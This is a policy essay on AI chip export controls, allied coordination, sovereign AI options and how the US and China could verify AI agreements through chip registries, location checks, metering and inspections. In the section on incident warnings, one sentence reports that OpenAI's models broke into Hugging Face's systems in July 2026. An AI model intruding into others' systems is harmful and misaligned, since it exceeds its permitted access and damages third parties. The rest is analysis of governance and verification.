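The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. To sell a listed item to one of these countries, a member needed the consent of all the others.

The members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, had a common enemy, and the United States was paying for much of Western Europe's recovery. A 1951 American law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped banned goods. Even so, some companies broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

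COCOM's members dissolved it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, lets each member decide on its own licences. Members can no longer veto each other's sales, but any member can veto an addition to the common list. Russia is a member, so it can block a control designed to slow its own armed forces. China, Taiwan, Israel and the five countries that BIS named in November 2026 are not members.

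Like-minded governments have responded by adopting similar national lists without waiting for consensus. Britain, France, Canada, Germany, Italy and others did so in 2024, mostly for quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the know-how for the newest type of transistor. The United States added comparable controls that September, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted matching ones. The European Union put many of these items on its common list in 2025.

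The countries' control lists overlap heavily, but the laws behind them differ. American rules on AI chips can apply to a branch in Norway if its parent company is headquartered in China, and to goods made abroad with American tools. Other governments mostly control what leaves their own territory, and have generally not adopted rules based on where a parent company is headquartered. Japan's rules for chipmaking equipment require licences for most destinations and simplify the process for friendly ones, without naming China.

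### When other suppliers fill the gap

Suppose a rival buys 100 chips a year, 80 from one country and 20 from others. The first country stops selling, and the others replace half of what it withheld. The rival's supply then falls by

80% × (1 − 0.5) = 40%

The rival still gets 60 chips. The first country has lost all 80 of its sales, while the others have increased theirs from 20 to 60. They would give up those 40 extra sales if they agreed not to fill the gap, so they have a reason to refuse even if they share the first country's fears.

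| Share of withheld chips that others replace | Fall in the rival's supply | Sales lost for each chip denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1 |
| Half | 40% | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 8% | 10 |

This calculation assumes that all chips are equally good. If the replacements are slower or less reliable, it understates the rival's loss. But the share of chips that is replaced also tends to rise over time, because the blocked sales give other companies a reason to expand.

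ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Dutch government has been able to keep them out of China since 2019 without help from any other supplier country. Companies in more than one country make etching and cleaning machines. When the United States restricted sales of these machines to China in October 2022, the American manufacturer Lam Research warned that it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue the next year. Its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron, did not yet face equivalent limits.

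Washington therefore needed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their exports too. The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which are one generation behind its extreme ultraviolet machines. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines, so a Dutch limit alone would have left China with another possible supplier.

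The new rules did not immediately reduce ASML's business in China. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to about 41 per cent in 2024, as Chinese factories took delivery of earlier orders and bought older models that were still legal. In October 2023 the United States used its own law to restrict two of those models for some Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing both models, so ASML applied to it instead of the US government.

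Allies also have to consider Chinese retaliation. China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in July 2023, weeks before the Japanese rules took effect. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and Beijing blocked exports from the company's plant in China. European carmakers soon ran short of cheap, simple chips. That dispute was about control of a company rather than an export licence, but any government asked to join an American restriction will take it into account.

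### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set terms for the whole world at once. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those willing to accept security conditions. In practice, a buyer's access depended heavily on its country:

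- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members. Their companies could buy chips with few restrictions.
- The middle tier contained most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states. Imports under ordinary licences counted towards a national limit.
- The bottom tier contained China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries, plus Macau. They faced a presumption of denial.

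The national limit through 2027 was a total processing performance of 790 million. That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, rated at 15,832 each, or half the number xAI had installed at one site in Memphis by late 2024. A middle-tier government could double the limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and companies that passed a security review could import additional chips that did not count toward it.

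Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier. The European Commission objected that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Goods move freely inside the EU's single market, but the rule would have made a data centre in Berlin much easier to supply than one an hour's drive away in Poland. Poland hosts American troops, and its government asked why an ally on NATO's eastern border was treated as a greater risk than Ireland, which is not in NATO. The limit also threatened the data-centre industries that Singapore and the Gulf states were already building.

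### Deals with individual governments

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and began negotiating with countries individually. That month the president visited the Gulf and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Under a preliminary agreement, the United Arab Emirates could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The rule would ordinarily have limited it to about 50,000 over three years.

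Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The Gulf governments could offer cheap energy and large investments in the United States. Poland and Portugal have much less to offer, so bilateral deals may not treat them better than the tiers did.

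An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages. Groups of companies would offer chips, data-centre services, models and applications together, with help from federal lenders. The administration wanted foreign countries to build on American technology before China could sell them an alternative. Less than a year later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed those potential customers that Washington could suddenly withdraw part of the package.

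### How the five named countries responded

In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. None of their governments simply adopted the American controls as its own.

Singapore came closest to full cooperation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country does not enforce other states' export controls but will help American officials inspect companies there, as it did at Megaspeed in 2025 (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Most never entered the country, so Singapore's customs officers could not have inspected them. Wong thought Singapore could manage the loss of transshipment business and was more concerned about local users' access to chips. Singapore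 and the United States agreed to work on "trusted access" for those users.

Malaysia has more at stake. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts its data-centre investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with the US rules, and the government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for the buyers' names.

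On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Although his position concerns chip manufacturing rather than data centres, it shows that Malaysia is willing to let Washington direct American companies but not those of other countries.

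Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports that Thailand's investment board expected little harm from US chip export controls because the country's main digital investors are American. Sales to American-owned buyers are exempt from the new country licence if the exporter files reports. But The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that this could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand. A Thai company that wants to run its own data centre still has to wait for a licence.

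Indonesia's communications minister announced three measures in response to US AI chip export controls, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Liputan6's *AS Batasi Ekspor Chip AI, RI Siapkan Jalur Diplomasi* (2026) reports that the government was also preparing a diplomatic approach to Washington.

Brazil's inclusion on the list was a surprise. BIS never explained it, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), which suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where ByteDance's TikTok plans a large data centre. Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the licence requirement could also affect a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy. If the Pecém explanation is right, a foreign company's planned investment has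 made it harder for the Brazilian state to buy chips.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains this kind of power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which the article calls the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which it calls the chokepoint effect. The main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send payment messages. The United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

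Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hubs in this sense, and so are the servers that run closed models. Governments that depend on a hub can tolerate the risk as long as its owner uses its power rarely and predictably. Each use makes alternatives more attractive, even to states that were not targeted.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is the usual precedent for allies building their own version of an American technology. Europeans relied on GPS, which the US military controlled and deliberately made less accurate for civilians until 2000. The Pentagon urged NATO governments in 2001 not to build a competitor, but EU governments approved Galileo's development the next year. It began services in December 2016, years late and at a cost of about €10 billion. By then the Americans and Europeans had agreed to make the two systems compatible. Phones now use both, so Europe has a backup without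 having given up GPS.

The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other countries a similar reason to look for a backup. European officials complained, but there is little sign so far that allied governments or companies have abandoned American models. Singapore's request for trusted access, made after the November rule, is also more consistent with wanting guarantees than with wanting to stop using them. This is weak evidence against Farrell and Newman's prediction, because Anthropic's public model was back within three weeks and a backup can take years to build (Galileo took more than 14).

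It is also harder for a country to leave a technology hub when the alternative belongs to the hub owner's rival. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system built on Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, but withdrew the remarks within days, after they drew attention in Washington. Switching software attracts less notice. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used Meta's Llama.

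### What smaller states can build

Building a leading model at home would be the most complete answer. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this out of reach for nearly every country, because two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. They estimate that the cost of staying at the front grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

A single large training run is surprisingly affordable. At the realistic speed used earlier for an H100, about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs

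70,000,000 × $2 = $140 million

Many middle-sized countries could pay that once. Experiments, data and staff would add a great deal to the bill, and after three years of growth at Woodward and Rogoyski's rates, a comparable run would cost between $1.1 billion and $6 billion. The higher figure may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Even so, a government would have to keep spending to keep up with newer models, whereas Galileo only had to reach a fixed standard of accuracy.

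Countries can more easily afford the hardware if they pool their money. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One site filled with H100s could complete the 10^26-operation training run in about a month, and the chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. Members would still have to agree on where to build the site, whose researchers use it first and who may use the finished model. They would also probably buy most of the chips from Nvidia, so the project would reduce Europe's dependence on American models but not on American hardware.

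Running somebody else's open model is much cheaper than developing one. A thousand H100 chips would cost about $30 million and could hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights. That would give a group of hospitals and ministries a service that no foreign company could switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski regard control over data, rules for use and the running of models as a realistic form of sovereignty. They would combine it with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and better basic security.

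This option is getting cheaper. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 system, fell more than 280-fold in two years. But lower running costs don't enable a country to train models, and a country that buys the service from abroad becomes dependent on the provider instead of on chips.

A country that runs its own copies of AI models is still vulnerable in two ways. Buyers in Brazil or Indonesia now need an American licence for the thousand chips this takes. The best open models are Chinese, and Beijing could withhold their successors. If it did, after a year or two the country's existing copy would be well behind what attackers were using.

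Small states can also train models for needs that large developers neglect. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on a public supercomputer with data in more than 1,000 languages. It did not match the leading models of the time, but Switzerland can inspect and adapt every part of it.

### Tight common controls or loyal customers

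The case for tight common controls is that when no other supplier fills the gap, each lost sale leaves the rival with one fewer chip, and no company loses business to a less scrupulous foreign competitor. Common enforcement matters as much as common control lists, because smugglers use the ports with the weakest checks. Supporters can also argue that even a short delay in a rival's military use might be worth more than the lost sales.

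Supporters of a looser system argue that customers in countries such as Malaysia and Poland help pay for the next generation of American chips, and give Washington some leverage as long as they expect a reliable supply. If these customers have to wait for permission that Washington can withdraw, they have a reason to keep Huawei as a second supplier, and their orders help Huawei improve. The United States would then lose the power to cut off their chip supply. It would also lose the ability to monitor these customers' data centres, since no American exporter would be filing reports on Huawei's Ascend chips.

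Both arguments depend on how quickly another supplier can provide the item, which varies widely. Nobody has produced a substitute for ASML's best machines in seven years, so common controls on them are well justified. For models, the looser system is easier to justify than the stricter one whenever an open equivalent will appear within months. AI chips fall in between. Huawei cannot yet make enough to supply both China and South-East Asia, so Washington has some time to be strict with partners, but every year of strictness strengthens Huawei's Ascend chip business.

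The United States can keep tight limits on China and still treat its partners predictably. It could promise a country several years of supply in return for inspections and good customs records, which is close to what Singapore is seeking. Granting Malaysia's request for the importers' names would be an easy first step. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Commerce Department can release them if it finds that doing so is in the national interest. BIS will now receive those names whenever a non-American buyer in Malaysia needs a licence.

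## What rivals could agree on and how they could check it

Washington and Beijing could also agree to limit some uses of AI, instead of each trying to keep technology from the other. Each would then want to know whether the other was keeping its promise. A simple game between two states shows how much depends on how soon one discovers that the other has broken its promise.

In each period, each state chooses whether to keep to a limit or secretly break it. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

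| | B restrains itself | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both get 1 instead of 3. Playing repeatedly gives them something to lose. Suppose cheating goes unnoticed for k periods and then ends cooperation for good, so that both get 1 from then on. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. Averaged over all periods with these weights, restraint is worth 3 and cheating is worth

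4 × (1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k = 4 − 3δ^k

Restraint therefore holds only if

δ^k ≥ (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1) = 1/3

A cheater gains 4 − 3 over restraint in each period before discovery, and its payoff falls by 4 − 1 once the other state finds out. At δ = 0.9 the condition allows about ten periods of undetected cheating, and at δ = 0.7 about three. Inspectors therefore have some time to catch a cheat, but less when governments care less about the future. A president who expects the AI race to be decided within two years gives little weight to what comes later. Even fast detection doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a state that expects its rival to cheat still does best by cheating too.

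The game treats the two states as equally strong. If one is ahead and gets 2 from open competition, its condition becomes δ^k ≥ (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = 1/2. Detection can then take up to six periods at δ = 0.9, but only one at δ = 0.7. If the leader expects 3 or more from competition, no inspection system can make restraint worthwhile for it.

The game also leaves out private firms. A company might exceed a limit without telling its government, and the rival could not easily tell whether the company had disobeyed or the government had been dishonest. The game's payoffs are common knowledge, whereas real governments are unsure who gains from restraint. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while President Trump resisted curbs. Trump was reluctant because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according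 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An American official could suspect that China wants to slow the United States, and a Chinese official could suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind.

The game also assumes that a cheating state loses its advantage once it is caught. A state that secretly trains a model keeps the weights even after it is caught, so these numbers may understate the temptation to cheat.

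### Five ways of checking

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The main options differ in how well they work and in what they would show a rival.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | How it could fail | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Feasible for new chips if makers cooperate | Older, smuggled and undeclared chips are missing | The size of the national stock |
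| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Early software exists | Stolen keys, or chips kept offline | Where the data centres are |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performs | Years away | Tampering, or chips without meters | The amount of computing, though not its content |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are present and, with good records, what they ran | Counting is possible now if the host agrees | Undeclared sites or false records | Layout, security and perhaps trade secrets |
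| Power and satellite monitoring | Large sites and how heavily they are used | Ready for rough detection | Small sites, or other work that looks the same | Little that satellites can't already see |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that would track chips and their main components through the supply chain. Nvidia and TSMC could supply much of the data for new American-designed chips. But only China could supply the figures for Huawei's chips, and smuggled chips would be missing unless their owners declared them. The registry would therefore mostly serve as a list for inspectors to compare with the chips they find.

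### Locating chips

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away by cable

A server in Singapore could time a chip's reply, signed with a key stored on the chip, to confirm that the chip was not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. It could not confirm whether the chip was in Malaysia or Indonesia. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake the chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract the key and use it in another device near the server. Keeping the chip offline would also hide its position, though officials could treat a long silence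 as a warning.

American legislators want to require such checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. The bill does not appear to have become law. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who supports the bill, also proposed stopping chips without a proper licence from starting up. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

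China's internet regulator treated location tracking and remote shutoff as one threat when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in July 2025. Its notice cited American calls for tracking, and claims that the technology to locate chips and switch them off remotely was already mature. Nvidia's chief security officer called back doors and off switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of servers, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

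A location check doesn't need an off switch, but a Chinese buyer who can't inspect the chip's internal software must take the seller's word that there isn't one. An agreement between the United States and China would require software that both could inspect and a timing server that both trusted. The US bills provide for neither because they were written to enforce US export rules.

### Measuring what chips do

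A chip's location doesn't show how it is used, so some researchers want chips to count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined adversary because they were designed for debugging and the chip's internal software can access them. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip to deduct each authorised computation from an allowance. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent.

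Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, though a single break-in would defeat it. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and another four years to deploy it widely. If they started now, metering would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, but the millions of chips already in use would still have no meters.

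Power monitoring is available sooner. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, and infrared images can reveal its heat. A cluster of 758 chips, the American licensing threshold for rented computing, draws about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary office building. Even at a large site, climate simulation can look like AI training, and no published study has measured how often power monitoring would misclassify them.

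Adding network and chip-usage data helps identify AI training. In cooperative tests, software did this with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clusters are secretly training models, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. Most of the alarms are false, so if two governments ended cooperation at the first alarm, their agreement would soon collapse.

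Inspectors could investigate the alarms. If the host lets them in, they can easily count chips and compare serial numbers with a registry. Finding out what the chips computed is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces to see whether the fingerprints matched. Repeating the work requires the developer's weights and data, so it would have to be done on a machine both sides trust. A visit would also show a rival where a site is vulnerable to theft or attack.

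Ansari argues that governments should not wait for unbreakable devices. It may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals used by international nuclear inspectors. That standard fits the game well, because a state that expects to be discovered refrains from cheating, even if it could succeed for a while.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The promises made so far require almost no verification of this kind. The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic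 Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then.

Neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures, but the promise is still fairly credible because a government gains little by letting software start a nuclear war. In the game, the payoff from cheating is less than 3, so restraint doesn't depend on inspections.

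The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

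The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The dialogue's next session was due by the end of November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

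When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention a new agreement on military AI.

The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules differ, because a ship's defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile might break the first but not the second.

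Trump's own account was vaguer. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports only that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails on AI. The White House does not appear to have published a text, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The official statements therefore establish a shared preference for human control, but the only evidence of a rule extending the Lima promise to other military operations is Bessent's statement.

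China and the United States may also want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China seemed to see the earlier talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, like climate talks, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. That comparison should worry the United States, because China suspended climate talks in August 2022 to protest a congressional leader's visit to Taiwan.

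### Starting with what each side can see

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect them with its own instruments. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. The treaty barely slowed the arms race, because both superpowers then held more tests underground than they had held in total before it. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.

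Publishing a model's weights is as visible as an atmospheric nuclear test. If the two governments agreed not to allow publication of models above a certain level of hacking or biological ability, each would learn of a breach within hours, and k would be close to zero. Such a rule would help keep dangerous weights from terrorists and criminal gangs, which neither government wants to arm. The governments would need common tests, and the exchange of testing methods Bessent described could be a start. But the rule would restrict China most, because its companies publish the strongest open models, and developers in other countries, such as France or Canada, would remain free to publish.

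Weights can also reach such groups through theft. Neither side can easily check how well the other's developers protect their weights, but both already have a strong reason to protect them. Sharing advice on how to keep weights from criminals might therefore be useful even without inspections.

Incident warnings are easier still, because a government gains little by concealing an accident that the victim will probably notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another Western company. Had they entered a Chinese electricity company's network instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a prompt warning could have prevented retaliation. But a government may be embarrassed to report an accident, and its rival may not believe the warning.

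The channel also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for building a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular exercises with invented incidents would be an inexpensive way to do that and would force officials to decide what counts as serious.

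Limits on attack tools are harder to check. Both governments could ban companies from selling AI built to write malicious code, and China's draft export ban is already a step in that direction. Neither is likely to give up its own military hacking tools, which are easy to hide and copy. They might promise not to use them against hospitals or power grids, but a violation could go undiscovered for years. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. If a period in the game is a year, a five-year delay is within the limit at δ = 0.9 and well beyond it at δ = 0.7.

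The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a broad promise can fail without inspectors. After it took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but couldn't prove it, and Russia admitted it only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching violations. AI companies would make the same objection, because data centres, like biology laboratories, do legitimate work that resembles prohibited work.

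### Limits on computing power

Al Ramiah and colleagues would go much further than these narrow agreements. They want governments to be able to halt all training runs above a set number of operations, using registries, licences, limits on chip production and caps built into chips. Their best argument is that tests of dangerous abilities cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a compute limit prevents the model from being trained. Incident warnings and publication rules let both countries keep building stronger systems in private.

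But a compute limit needs most of the checks in the table to work at once, and it becomes harder to police over time. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about a month. If better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, the limit would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years to have the same effect. A cheat could then exceed it with 12,500 chips in a month, or with about 1,600 in eight months. Those 1,600 chips would draw little more than two megawatts, so monitoring power use might never reveal them.

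Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the limit to need regular revision, and suggest using tests of models' abilities to decide when to lower it. Two rivals would have to negotiate each reduction, knowing that it would constrain one of them more than the other. The United States has far more computing power and would probably give up more under an equal limit. A limit in proportion to existing stocks would preserve the American lead, which Beijing has little reason to accept.

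Governments could prepare for such a limit without agreeing to one. They could exchange figures for their largest data centres, let technicians test inspections at a few ordinary commercial sites, and pay for research on meters whose designs both sides could examine. Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated over roughly the same years that metering would take to develop, so the time for this is limited. A meter fitted by Nvidia and TSMC would cover most advanced chips today. If China trains its best models on Huawei's chips by 2034, Huawei will have to fit the meter too, and Beijing will have to let others inspect it.
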